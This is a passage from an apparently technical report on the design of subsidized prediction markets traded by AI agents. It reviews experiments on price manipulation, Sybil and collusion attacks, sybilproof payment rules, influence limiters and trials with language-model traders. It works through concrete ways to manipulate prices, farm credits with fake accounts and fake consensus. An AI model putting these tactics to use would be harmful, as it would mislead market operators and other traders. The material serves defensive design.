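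The software market can therefore withstand a stake of about $870 if the operator uses a ten-day median, and $19 if it uses the closing price. To withstand a $1 million stake, honest agents would need about $4.8 million to spend on corrections, and b would have to be large enough to make those corrections worthwhile for them. An operator without such agents should not let the price alone decide the contract. It could use the market to choose which packages to have inspected, then base the final decision on the inspections. These figures don't account for an attacker that can change the event, for example by keeping a flaw from being reported.

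## What experiments with human traders found about manipulation

An attempt to manipulate the price fails if other traders notice it and have the money and incentive to reverse it. Economists have tested how often real traders do this by paying people to distort laboratory markets and by placing misleading bets in public ones. The price recovered within an hour in some of these markets, but part of the distortion remained after 60 days in others.

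The laboratory markets described here were double auctions, in which traders post offers to buy or sell and accept each other's offers. Jian and Sami used a scoring rule in their laboratory markets, but they tested bluffing for trading profit rather than attacks by someone with an outside stake. A field experiment on Manifold, which has an automated market maker, comes closest to the operator's situation.

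### Bonuses for a wrong price

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter ran an early test in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. An asset could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half were told the second, so their combined information identified the payout. Some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The bonus did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders knew it gave those traders a reason to push prices up and adjusted for it.

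An operator's agents may not know which way an attacker is trying to move the price, since either the package's seller or a security auditor could be responsible for a suspicious trade.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added people who watch the market and have to act on it. Eight traders exchanged tickets worth either 100 or nothing. Each trader had a clue that was right two times in three, the same accuracy as the $1 examinations in the software example. Five observers with no clues watched the trading and guessed what the ticket was worth, earning 250 units for a correct guess. In some markets, four traders also had a target value, which changed between rounds and was unrelated to the ticket's worth, and each earned a bonus of 40 units for every observer who guessed the target.

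The four manipulators tried to move prices. Tila and Porter report in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information* that average prices were 7 points higher when the target was 100, but no lower when it was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' guesses became less accurate.

The manipulators had fairly weak incentives to attack. They kept their trading profits and losses, so an attack cost them money. They also shared a target, and Deck and colleagues note that each would have preferred to let the others pay for the attack.

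Tila and Porter then showed new observers the price histories of the same markets, but not the stream of offers. The table gives Tila and Porter's estimates of how often these observers guessed what someone who knew all eight clues would have guessed. It covers rounds in which seven of the eight clues agreed.

| What observers saw | No manipulators | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and trades as they happened | 83% | 76% |
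| Price history only | 76% | 54% |

With manipulators in the market, observers who saw only the price history did no better than chance. Even observers who watched the market live did somewhat worse than they did without manipulators, a statistically significant drop in Tila and Porter's regression. This weakens the earlier finding that manipulation did no harm.

An LMSR market has no stream of offers, since agents trade directly with the program. An operator who looks only at the price therefore has about as much information as the observers who did worst. But the operator can also see the size of each trade and the account that made it, which may make up for some of the missing information.

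### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to give manipulation the best chance of working. Eight traders started each three-minute period with 300 units of cash and a clue that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 periods of one session, a ninth trader joined with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. This trader knew the correct answer, and their pay depended only on misleading the observers. They earned $6.25 if the observers put half their money on the wrong answer and $12.50 if the observers put all of it there. Four people who had been among the better earners in earlier sessions took turns in this role.

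The observers divided 100 units between the two possible answers. A proper scoring rule determined their payments, so each observer's split showed their confidence. Deck and colleagues compared the average price and the observers' bets with the ideal forecast, the probability implied by all eight clues.

| Session | Total cash | Correlation of price with ideal forecast | Correlation of observers' bets with ideal forecast |
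|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 2,400 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, extra cash | 3,600 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator in most periods | 3,600 when active | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08 |

The session with extra cash shows that more money in the market does not alone explain the collapse. Inexperienced observers did worse than chance in the manipulated session, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the correct answer.

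The manipulators mostly destroyed information instead of creating a convincing false forecast. The average price was 15.7 points from 50 in periods without a manipulator and 7.9 points from 50 in periods with one. Their methods varied, and in one period a manipulator took part in 82% of trades and kept the price flat by accepting whatever offers other traders posted.

The experiment has two important weaknesses. Deck and colleagues ran one session per treatment, so one unusual group of traders could account for much of the difference. Prices were also inaccurate even without a manipulator, when shares that turned out to be worthless traded at an average of 61.

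It also differed from the experiment by Oprea and colleagues in that the manipulator acted alone, had more money, knew the answer and did not care about trading losses. The results cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but a seller protecting a $1 million contract would share most of them. If the forty agents in the software market have $100 each, an attacker with a third of all the money would have $2,000, close to the $2,100 needed to exhaust the honest agents' funds with repeated pushes.

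The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods they were active in, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting cash. This was probably because the manipulators knew the answer and traded against people who didn't. Formulas for the cost of an attack rely on the price being accurate before the attack. When it isn't, an informed attacker may be able to mislead the operator and make money too.

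*Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008) tested a simpler attacker, a robot that knew nothing about the asset. Deck and colleagues report that in a later version of this work, the robot bought early and sold late regardless of profit. It raised average prices when the asset was worth little and some traders knew this, but it did not significantly change the last price. The robot made money on average.

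In Deck and colleagues' markets, periods with a manipulator averaged about 26 trades, compared with 16 in periods without one. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, so the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still carried information about the answer. The best-paid observers followed that balance, while the worst-paid followed the price. An LMSR operator can watch for unusual volume but has no offers to examine.

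### When readers stop trusting the price

An accurate price is of little use to an operator who is afraid to act on it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, measured the losses this fear causes. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers. One of three answers was correct, and the traders together had enough information to work out which. They traded a separate share for each answer. The managers then saw the prices of all the trades and voted on a policy. The policy that matched the correct answer earned each manager 400 units, a policy that matched a wrong answer lost them 400 each, and a safe option earned them 100 each.

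In some periods, two of the traders were manipulators who would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the rest, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators being present.

| | Correct answer had the highest price | Managers voted for the answer with the highest price |
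|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% |

Without actual manipulation, the market still identified the correct answer, but suspicion made managers less willing to follow it. If they had always followed the highest price in these markets, they would have earned 374 units on average. Their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less.

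Managers also lost money by overreacting to real manipulation. Voting for the answer with the highest price would still have earned them more than the 100 units from the safe option. Their votes earned less than 100 because many managers voted for an answer with a low market price.

An operator can guard against this by deciding before trading starts how it will use the price. But an attacker who learns the rule also learns exactly how far to push the price.

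A large gap between the top two prices usually identified the correct answer, even in manipulated markets. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it belonged to the correct answer in 25 of 28 cases. This test does not apply directly to an LMSR. In Choo and colleagues' markets, a true answer and a false one could both trade at high prices, so managers could see that there was a dispute. LMSR prices always add up to 1, so buying shares in a false answer lowers the price of the true one and hides the dispute.

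### Attacks on election markets and horse races

Prices in large public markets have often recovered quickly after manipulation. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examined trading on TradeSports, an exchange that handled more than $15 million in bets on the 2004 US presidential election. On October 15, one trader drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Three minutes after the attack ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a smaller attack in September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

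Rhode and Strumpf calculate that the October trader would have lost more than 10% by buying the shares back at once. The attack may still have succeeded, because it involved about $20,000 and received coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also attacked a market themselves. During the 2000 presidential election, they placed random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, amounting to about 2% of trading volume. Prices typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours. The exchange ran two markets that depended on the same vote share, so when Rhode and Strumpf attacked only one, traders could still see the undistorted forecast in the other. Their 15 bets were too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

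In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then canceled them. A racetrack pools the bets and divides them among the winners, so the odds on a horse depend on its share of the money. Camerer compared each horse he bet on with another in the same race that had started at similar odds. His bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money from other bettors, but the net effect was close to zero.

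He canceled the bets after about 12 minutes, which removed their direct effect on the odds. His experiment therefore tests whether other bettors copy a large bet, but not whether they would reverse one that stays in place. Horse races are also frequent enough for bettors to develop similar ideas about what the odds should be.

### 817 pushes on Manifold

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* reports an experiment in which two economists placed bets to move market prices and left those bets in place. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 yes/no questions on Manifold and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another and did not bet in the third. The questions had 27 traders each on average and covered subjects such as elections, wars and AI. The traders did not know about the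 experiment, and automated programs did a large portion of the trading on the site.

The pushes created a 10-point gap between prices in the raised and lowered groups. If traders had fully corrected the pushes, the gap would have returned to zero.

| Time after the push | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 1.4 |

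Traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week and very little over the next three. The gap at 60 days is less certain, and anything from about 3 to 8 points would fit the data. But even a 3-point gap would mean that part of the push lasted two months.

Recovery varied widely between markets. The table shows how much of the gap had closed after a week.

| Type of market | With this feature | Without it |
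|---|---|---|
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Trades in the 24 hours before the push | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |

The comparison for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the other two only at the 10% level. The experimenters did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may have recovered faster for another reason, such as easier questions.

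Weak incentives could also explain why the pushes lasted. Manifold's users traded in a play currency that they could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar. The experimenters excluded any market where a push would have cost more than 200 units, or $2. At a price of 0.50, that limit corresponds to an LMSR with b of about $19. A trader certain that 0.50 was the right price could expect to earn only about 10 cents by restoring it.

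A follow-up between December 2024 and February 2025 used 110 Manifold markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The experimenters pushed these prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. At a price of 0.50, that cost implies a b of about $190 and a reward of about 60 cents for fully correcting the price. Prices again recovered only partly in the six days with complete data.

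Among markets with trades in the previous 24 hours, traders undid 43% of the push in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones. The larger reward made no visible difference, although 110 markets are too few to rule one out. The cash markets seemed to recover faster overall, but they also had more trading.

### Why traders may leave part of a push in place

The explanation in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* is that traders learn from the price. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance and sees the market at 55% may conclude that other people know something. That trader then raises their own estimate and has less reason to bet against the push. In the paper's model, each trader's new belief is

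λ × market price + (1 − λ) × original belief,

where λ, the learning rate, runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, traders adopt the market price completely and never correct it.

Even with no learning, traders in the basic simulation reversed only about 40% of a push, because they were risk-averse and had limited money. A lasting push therefore doesn't prove that traders were learning. Prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could consult another forecast. This is better evidence of learning, but only about 76 of the 817 questions were of this kind.

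The stopping-price formula for risk-averse traders in an LMSR can be extended to include learning. Let T be the traders' total risk tolerance in dollars, and suppose that each trader moves a fraction λ of the way from their own log-odds to the market's. When trading stops, the share of the push that remains, measured in log-odds, is

b / (b + (1 − λ)T).

The table applies this to forty agents with a risk tolerance of $10 each, so that T is $400.

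| Liquidity parameter | No learning | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = $20 | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| b = $100 | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| b = $400 | 50% | 67% | 91% |

A larger subsidy makes it more expensive to push the price by a given amount, but more of that push also lasts unless the agents bring more money. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* predicts something similar for high-value markets, and adds that an expensive trade may look better informed and so persuade more people. Nobody has yet tested this experimentally in markets of that size.

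Agents need a way to check a surprising price for themselves. An operator can't solve the problem by telling them to ignore the price, because an agent with no evidence about the package is right to give the price a lot of weight, even though this lets a push last.

The size of the price change probably matters too. Traders can easily mistake a 5-point change for a reaction to ordinary news, while the 44-point drop on TradeSports was obviously strange. The Manifold experiment tested only one size, with one bet per market. A patient attacker might well do better with several small bets of different sizes.

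### What a subsidy can change

The table lists the conditions that favored recovery or protected the people relying on the market.

| Condition | Evidence | Can a subsidy provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many active traders | Traders undid 51% of a push in a week in recently active Manifold markets and 19% in the others | Partly, by making trading profitable |
| Traders have their own evidence | Pushes last longer in simulations when traders rely on the price | Yes, if b is high enough to pay for research |
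| Another forecast is available | Traders undid 47% of a push on questions that were also on Metaculus and 23% on the others | Not through b, but the operator can pay for a forecast and publish it |
| Honest traders have most of the money | Prices lost their information when Deck and colleagues' manipulator had a third of the cash | No, a higher b makes corrections more expensive too |
| The attacker cares about trading losses | Oprea and colleagues' manipulators did, and observers were still able to use the market | No, though a higher b makes the losses larger |
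| Traders know that manipulators are present | The correct answer had the highest price in 75% of Choo and colleagues' manipulated markets when traders knew, and 68% when they only suspected | No |
| Observers can see the offers | Tila and Porter's observers did no better than chance on manipulated markets without them | No, an LMSR has no offers to show |

A subsidy helps most by paying agents to find their own evidence. If the agents are copies of one model and share its errors, an independent forecast published alongside the market would let them compare the price with an outside estimate. That forecast might cost no more than one examination of the package.

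Raising b beyond what research requires is a poor defense unless the agents also have more money to trade with. If they did not learn from the price, the same forty agents would leave about 6% of a push in place at b = $27.40 and 20% at b = $100. But the smaller market is cheaper to attack, so it is more important to use a median price over several days.

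## Stopping one party from profiting from many identities

Forty accounts that agree may all belong to one owner, since software can easily open accounts. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents in such markets, lists Sybil manipulation, in which one party uses many identities, as a security risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them.

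The LMSR itself gives an owner no reason to open a second account. The reasons come from rules that operators add to it.

### Why extra accounts earn nothing in the LMSR

At b = $100, an agent that raises the price from 0.50 to 0.90 pays $160.94 for 219.72 yes-shares. Suppose its owner splits the order equally among fifty accounts. The first account pays $2.22 for 4.39 shares, and the last pays $3.95 for the same number because the earlier purchases have raised the price. The fifty payments still add up to $160.94, and the shares still pay $219.72 if the answer is yes.

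An owner gains nothing by having its accounts trade against each other either. If one account buys yes-shares until the price rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and another buys no-shares until it returns to 0.50, together they spend $219.72 and hold 219.72 shares of each kind. Either the yes-shares or the no-shares will pay $1 each, so the owner gets back exactly what it spent.

Both results follow from path independence, since the LMSR's formula does not depend on who made a trade. Conitzer points out that an operator that scored every account separately would pay again for each copy of the same information.

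Because of this neutrality, if one owner runs all forty accounts, the operator pays no more than it would pay a single trader, but its forecast reflects only what that owner knows.

### Rules that make an extra account valuable

**Sign-up credits** are the most expensive mistake. Suppose the operator gives each new account $10 to spend on shares and lets it withdraw whatever the shares pay. One owner opens fifty accounts and uses them to buy yes-shares and no-shares alternately, which keeps the price near 0.50. The accounts end up with about 500 shares of each kind, worth about $500 whatever the outcome. The market maker breaks even on these trades, but the operator has given away $500 in credits, more than seven times the loss cap of $69.31, and learned nothing about the package.

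Letting accounts withdraw only their profits halves the damage. The 25 winning accounts turn $250 of credit into $500, so their owner can still withdraw about $250. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) explains more generally that a mechanism rewards uninformed forecasters and encourages Sybils if nobody can lose money.

Credits can also pay for attacks. Pushing the software price from 0.80 to 0.50 costs $47.00, which the package's seller could cover with credits from five accounts, risking none of its own money.

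**Rewards for participation or volume** have a similar effect. If the operator pays $1 to every account that trades, fifty accounts collect $50 by making one tiny trade each. If it instead pays 1% of trading volume, up to $5 per account, an account can earn the full $5 at no cost by twice buying the price up from 0.50 to 0.90 and selling everything back, which generates $643.78 of volume. Fifty accounts earn $250. A 1% trading fee would make this unprofitable, but it would also cancel the reward for honest agents.

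**Limits per account** mostly restrict agents that keep to one account. If no account may spend more than $20, an honest agent that believes the probability is 0.90 can raise the price from 0.50 only to 0.59, while an owner with nine accounts can raise it to 0.90. Limits on how far one trade can move the price fail in the same way.

**Track records** are easy to fake if an owner can abandon the bad ones. Suppose the operator gives more weight to accounts that have often been right. An owner who knows nothing about the questions opens 64 accounts and bets on six questions, each priced at 0.50. On each question, half of the accounts that have been right so far buy yes-shares and the other half buy no-shares. One account ends up right on all six, and the owner abandons the other 63. The bets cancel out, so the owner only has to tie up some cash to get the perfect record.

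A party that trades through several accounts can mislead other agents as well as the operator, because its trades look like agreement. Suppose no agent can get better evidence than an examination that is right two times in three. Five accounts raise the price in turn to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.97, which looks like five independent results. An honest agent that gets a "no" from its own examination will then lower the price only to 0.94. If the five accounts share one owner and one result, the correct price after that "no" is 0.50.

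Faking the four missing results costs the owner $54.95 on average at b = $100, the same as if one account had moved the price straight to 0.97. But a single account making that move would expose the lie, because no single examination justifies that price. Spreading the move across several accounts makes the lie more believable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of false consensus in any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. An operator should therefore not treat the number of accounts that agree with a price as evidence for it.

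### Collusion between separate agents

Forty agents with forty different owners can still coordinate. In the LMSR, a coalition earns what one trader would earn by making the same trades, and its members split the money.

Coordination can even help the operator. In the example with the client and the server, Alice and Bob each did better by letting the other trade first. If they pool what they know, they can report the answer immediately and share $69.31, so neither has a reason to wait. But a coalition with an outside stake can also pool its money for an attack.

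When the operator scores agents separately, a coalition can make a sure profit. Suppose the operator pays each agent by the logarithmic rule with b = $100, set so that a report of 0.50 earns nothing. One agent believes the event has a probability of 0.90, and another believes it is 0.60.

| Reports | Combined pay if yes | Combined pay if no |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.90 and 0.60 | $77.01 | −$183.26 |
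| Coordinated: both about 0.786 | $90.49 | −$169.78 |

Coordinating leaves the agents about $13 better off whatever the outcome. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that for a yes/no question, any coalition whose members disagree can secure such a gain under any strictly proper scoring rule. The members need not know they belong to a coalition. A web portal could collect their forecasts, submit the same blended forecast for everyone, pay each member what their own forecast would have earned, and keep the difference. A company that hosts many people's AI agents would be well placed to do the same.

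Chun and Shachter also found that a coalition can make a sure profit under a market scoring rule if an outsider trades before each member and the outsiders' forecasts don't depend on the members' reports. In the example, this would happen if someone returned the price to 0.50 before the second agent traded, whatever the first had done. Chun and Shachter call these conditions rather strong, and an outsider that learns from the price would not meet them.

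They doubted that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent such profits. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found one that does. It pays each of m experts their own quadratic score, minus (m − 1)² times the quadratic score of the other experts' average forecast, plus an adjustment that depends on that average. A coalition's total pay then depends only on the average of its members' reports, and changing that average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

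With forty agents, the multiplier is 39², or 1,521. If an agent's own report can change its pay by at most $1, the other agents' reports can change it by about $1,500. Few agents would accept that risk. The proof also assumes a fixed list of experts, so it does not cover an owner who adds accounts.

### Betting pools that ignore split accounts

*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) made resistance to Sybils a formal requirement. Each agent stakes money and reports a forecast, and the mechanism divides the combined stakes once the outcome is known. The mechanism is sybilproof if any group of accounts with identical reports can merge, split or move money among themselves, keeping their total stake the same, without changing the group's total payout or any outsider's payout under any outcome.

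Their weighted-score mechanism meets this requirement. An agent's profit is

stake × (its score − the average score of all agents, weighted by stake),

where the score comes from a proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. Suppose one agent stakes $10 on a forecast of 0.90, and the others stake $40 in total on 0.60. With the score 1 minus the squared error, the agent gains $1.20 if the answer is yes and loses $3.60 if it is no. If it splits its stake among five $2 accounts, each gains 24 cents or loses 72 cents, and the totals are unchanged.

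Lambert and colleagues proved in 2008 that only mechanisms of this type, with payouts that may also depend on the total staked, are sybilproof while meeting four other conditions. The mechanism must break even, treat agents alike and reward honesty, and a changed report that increases one agent's expected payout must not increase any other agent's.

The proofs assume that agents are risk-neutral, choose their stakes before their forecasts and don't change their beliefs in response to what others do. For agents that learn from others, Lambert and colleagues found in 2014 that the best report may differ slightly from the agent's true belief, and that the difference vanishes as each agent's share of the money becomes small. An owner with a large share can't reduce that share by opening more accounts.

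That definition of sybilproofness covers only accounts that submit the same report. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) uses one that also covers accounts with different reports, but requires only that splitting never raise an agent's expected profit. The paper also shows that a participant who knows nothing can make a sure profit if the others disagree. Suppose two agents stake $50 each on 0.40 and 0.80. A newcomer who stakes $100 on 0.60 gains $2 whatever happens. The paper's new mechanisms remain sybilproof, remove this opportunity and leave the money with the operator.

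These pools lose honest information because agents all report at the same time and can't build on each other's findings, as they can in a market. The pools also provide no subsidy to pay for research, and a rational agent may refuse to bet against others who might know more. An operator that already plans to pay for a forecast can use the LMSR, which is equally neutral toward split accounts.

### Making accounts earn their influence

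Sybilproof payments don't stop an owner that is willing to lose money. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an influence limiter, which restricts the harm each account can do until it has proved useful. It works on systems that predict whether someone will like an item, such as a book or a film. The limiter measures how much each account's rating moved the prediction and, once the person has rated the item, whether the move reduced the error. It then caps the harm an account's next rating can do at the good its past ratings have done, plus a small starting allowance.

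The operator chooses the most damage it will accept, c, and the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand, n. Each account's allowance is c/n, so n fake accounts can do at most c of net damage, but more than n can exceed that limit. Resnick and Sami proved that a system able to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to discard all the information that honest raters provide, which would make it useless.

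The same idea could limit how much an account may lose in a series of LMSR markets. If the operator accepts $50 of damage from 1,000 fake accounts, each account can start with an allowance of 5 cents. An honest agent whose examinations are right two times in three needs an allowance of $40.55 to move the price from 0.50 to 0.67 at b = $100. If the agent always finds the price at 0.50, its allowance grows fastest when the agent risks a third of it on each question. The allowance then typically grows by just under 6% per question and reaches $40.55 after about 118 questions. Withstanding ten times as many fake accounts would add about 41 questions.

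Because of this delay, the limiter discards some honest information. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c, and that any other method with the same protection must lose an amount of that order in the worst case.

The limiter suits an operator that asks many short questions in succession. It can do little for one 90-day question, or for 1,000 that all resolve on the same day, because no account can build a record before trading ends. It also limits only the net damage over all questions, so the package's seller could provide good forecasts on a hundred unimportant questions and then use the influence it has earned on the one that decides its $1 million contract. The limiter measures only the immediate effect of each rating, so it misses the harm a rating does by misleading later raters.

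*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses a broader problem, in which users meet in pairs and decide whether to interact. Each interaction can help or hurt them by at most ρ, and nobody knows in advance who is honest. The protocol gradually learns which pairs should interact, and it guarantees that any group of honest users does almost as well as if its members had dealt only with each other from the start. Several operators could use something similar to decide which forecasting agents to rely on.

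If each user has k interactions on average, each dishonest user adds at most on the order of ρk^(2/3) to the honest users' combined losses, so eight times as many interactions raise this limit only about fourfold. These losses include good interactions that the protocol rejected while it was learning. Christiano also proved that any protocol must allow a loss of at least the order of ρk^(1/2) per dishonest user, because honest users need that much experience to recognize a dishonest user.

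The guarantee assumes that honest users follow the protocol, although they could sometimes gain by understating how much they benefited. It also assumes verifiable identities, meaning that nobody can impersonate another account, but one person can still hold several accounts. Fifty fake users can therefore do about fifty times the damage of one, and Christiano writes that his bounds are too loose to discourage Sybil attacks. He suggests that new users pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction goes well. He also estimates that, with plausible settings, the protocol might need tens of thousands of interactions per user.

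### Choosing an entry rule

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, point out that ordinary mechanism design treats the cost of a new identity as infinite for everyone. Work on Sybil attacks usually treats it as zero or finite for the attacker and infinite for everyone else. An operator can set part of this cost through its entry rule. The table assumes that one owner wants fifty accounts in the 90-day software market.

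| Entry rule | Cost to the owner | Honest agents shut out or delayed | Who can still get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 refundable deposit | $2,500 tied up, or about $25 in interest at 4% a year | Those with less than $50 | Any owner with enough cash |
| $5 nonrefundable fee | $250 | Those that expect to earn less than $5 after research costs | An owner that gains more than $5 per account |
| Identity check | Finding fifty people who will lend their names | Those whose owners want to stay anonymous | An owner that rents or hijacks accounts |
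| Earned influence, starting at 5 cents | Many questions' worth of good forecasts | New ones, for about 118 questions | An owner that saves its influence for one question |

A refundable $50 deposit held for 90 days costs an attacker about 49 cents in interest, so it would not stop anyone from opening accounts to collect $10 credits. But it would stop an informed agent that has only $20, and the market would get none of that agent's information. Without the deposit, the agent could raise the price from 0.50 to 0.59 and, if it is right that the probability is 0.90, earn $12.99 on average.

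An agent with $60 can join, but if its $50 deposit stays locked up, it has only $10 to trade with and can raise the price to 0.55 instead of 0.73. The operator can avoid this loss by letting agents trade with their deposits. Sign-up credits would help agents with little cash the most, but they attract Sybils for the same reason. Paying such agents directly for examinations the operator can check is safer.

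A nonrefundable fee deters fake accounts more effectively but also takes away part of the subsidy. At b = $100, the first agent to run a $1 examination that is right two times in three expects to earn $4.66 after paying for it, so a $5 fee would keep that agent out.

Identity checks don't require agents to have money, and they are the only rule in the table that directly limits how many accounts one person can open. But they don't reveal who controls an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes attackers that take over other parties' agents instead of creating new ones, and those agents would already have passed the check.

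*AgentValve* limits how much payment a group of accounts can authorize based on how much trust outsiders have extended to the group, so fake accounts can't raise the limit by vouching for one another. In a forecasting market, a similar rule would favor agents that already have connections and could shut out an informed newcomer.

For the software question, the cheapest solution is to leave out the rules that make extra accounts valuable. If the operator gives no credits or participation rewards and sets no limits per account, it can let anyone open any number of accounts without paying more for the forecast. It needs identity checks only for rules that depend on ownership, such as one trade per owner. Neither open registration nor identity checks protect the forecast from an attacker willing to lose money, and open registration lets that attacker look like many separate traders.

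### What has been tested

Lambert, Resnick, Christiano and their colleagues proved theorems about idealized participants. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test with data from AI agents, though it concerns the reputations of service providers rather than forecasts. It uses 157 days of payment records from 16 blockchains, covering 66 million agent transactions that total $6.1 million. Its system rates a provider by following chains of past payments from providers the buyer already trusts, so a fake account that has done no business with anyone in that network adds little.

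Ramji and colleagues tested their ratings with simulated attackers and 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. The researchers chose the attackers' strategies, so the test doesn't show what other strategies a determined owner might discover.

No published experiment seems to have let paid participants open unlimited accounts in a subsidized forecasting market. An operator could run a small one before launch. It could set up a play-money copy of its market and offer a cash prize to anyone who can make a sure profit there with extra accounts. The copy should include every credit, reward and limit the operator plans to use.

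## What happens when the traders are AI agents

Theorems about honest reporting assume that traders reason perfectly, and the experiments on manipulation mostly tested people. In 2026, two experiments had language models trade in LMSR markets with b = 100, as in the software example. One tested whether agents can combine what they each know. The other tested how much copies of one model add to a forecast and how hostile agents affect it.

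### Three agents with pieces of the answer

Galanis ran 4,076 markets with three agents each. The agents traded on whether a company's quarterly profit would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes/no signals, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million, and each signal was equally likely to be yes or no. The agents knew how the signals determined the answer and which signals each agent could see. Each agent started with £1,000 and had one, two or three turns, taken in a fixed order.

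The experiment used four arrangements of signals and payoffs. In all four, the agents' combined signals determined the correct answer and the contract was separable, so in theory the price should reach that answer. The honest prices in the table show where the price would be after each agent's first turn if every agent moved it to its own belief and expected the others to do the same.

| Difficulty | Each agent sees | Yes-shares pay if | True signals | Honest prices | Median final probability of the correct answer |
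|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two agents' signals | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

The very hard case comes from an old puzzle in which each person can see every hat except their own. We call the signals A, B and C.

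1. The first agent sees that B and C are yes. The contract pays if A is no and is worthless if A is yes, so the agent's belief is 0.50. If B and C had both been no, the contract could not have paid and the agent would have moved the price to 0. The others can therefore rule that case out.
2. The second agent sees that A and C are yes, so its belief is also 0.50. If C had been no, this agent would have inferred that B was yes. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The price of 0.50 therefore reveals that C is yes.
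3. The third agent sees that A and B are yes and infers that C is too. With three yes signals the contract is worthless, so the agent moves the price to 0.

If the market opens at 0.50, the first two agents don't trade, and the third has to infer the answer from that. Most of these markets failed. Galanis notes that people in comparable experiments rarely reason more than two steps about what others know, and the agents' reasoning failed at about the same depth.

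The averages look worse than the medians. In the first 1,772 markets, the mean squared error of the final price was 0.266, barely below the 0.274 of the opening prices, which contained no information. A minority of markets ended almost certain of the wrong answer, which largely cancelled out the gains from the rest.

Honest trading would have earned the agents £25 each on average, but they lost £46 each. The market maker therefore gained about £138 per market instead of paying out £75. An operator whose market maker gains money keeps its subsidy because the agents' trades have, on average, worsened its forecast's logarithmic score.

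Each arrangement had only one set of true signals, which makes some results hard to interpret. The least capable teams ended near 0.75 in both the hard markets, where the contract was worth 1, and the very hard markets, where it was worth 0. So their apparent success in the hard markets probably reflects noisy trading.

The software question may be closer to the easy case. If every agent examines the whole package, it only has to combine the price with its own result. A question about how several components interact would require more inference. For that kind of question, the operator could open a market on each component, just as Galanis's question could become three markets on A, B and C. For each of those three markets, two of the three agents in the very hard case would already know the answer. Using three markets would raise the operator's maximum loss, to a combined £207.94 if each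 opens at 0.50 with b = £100.

### Instructions, messages and longer trading

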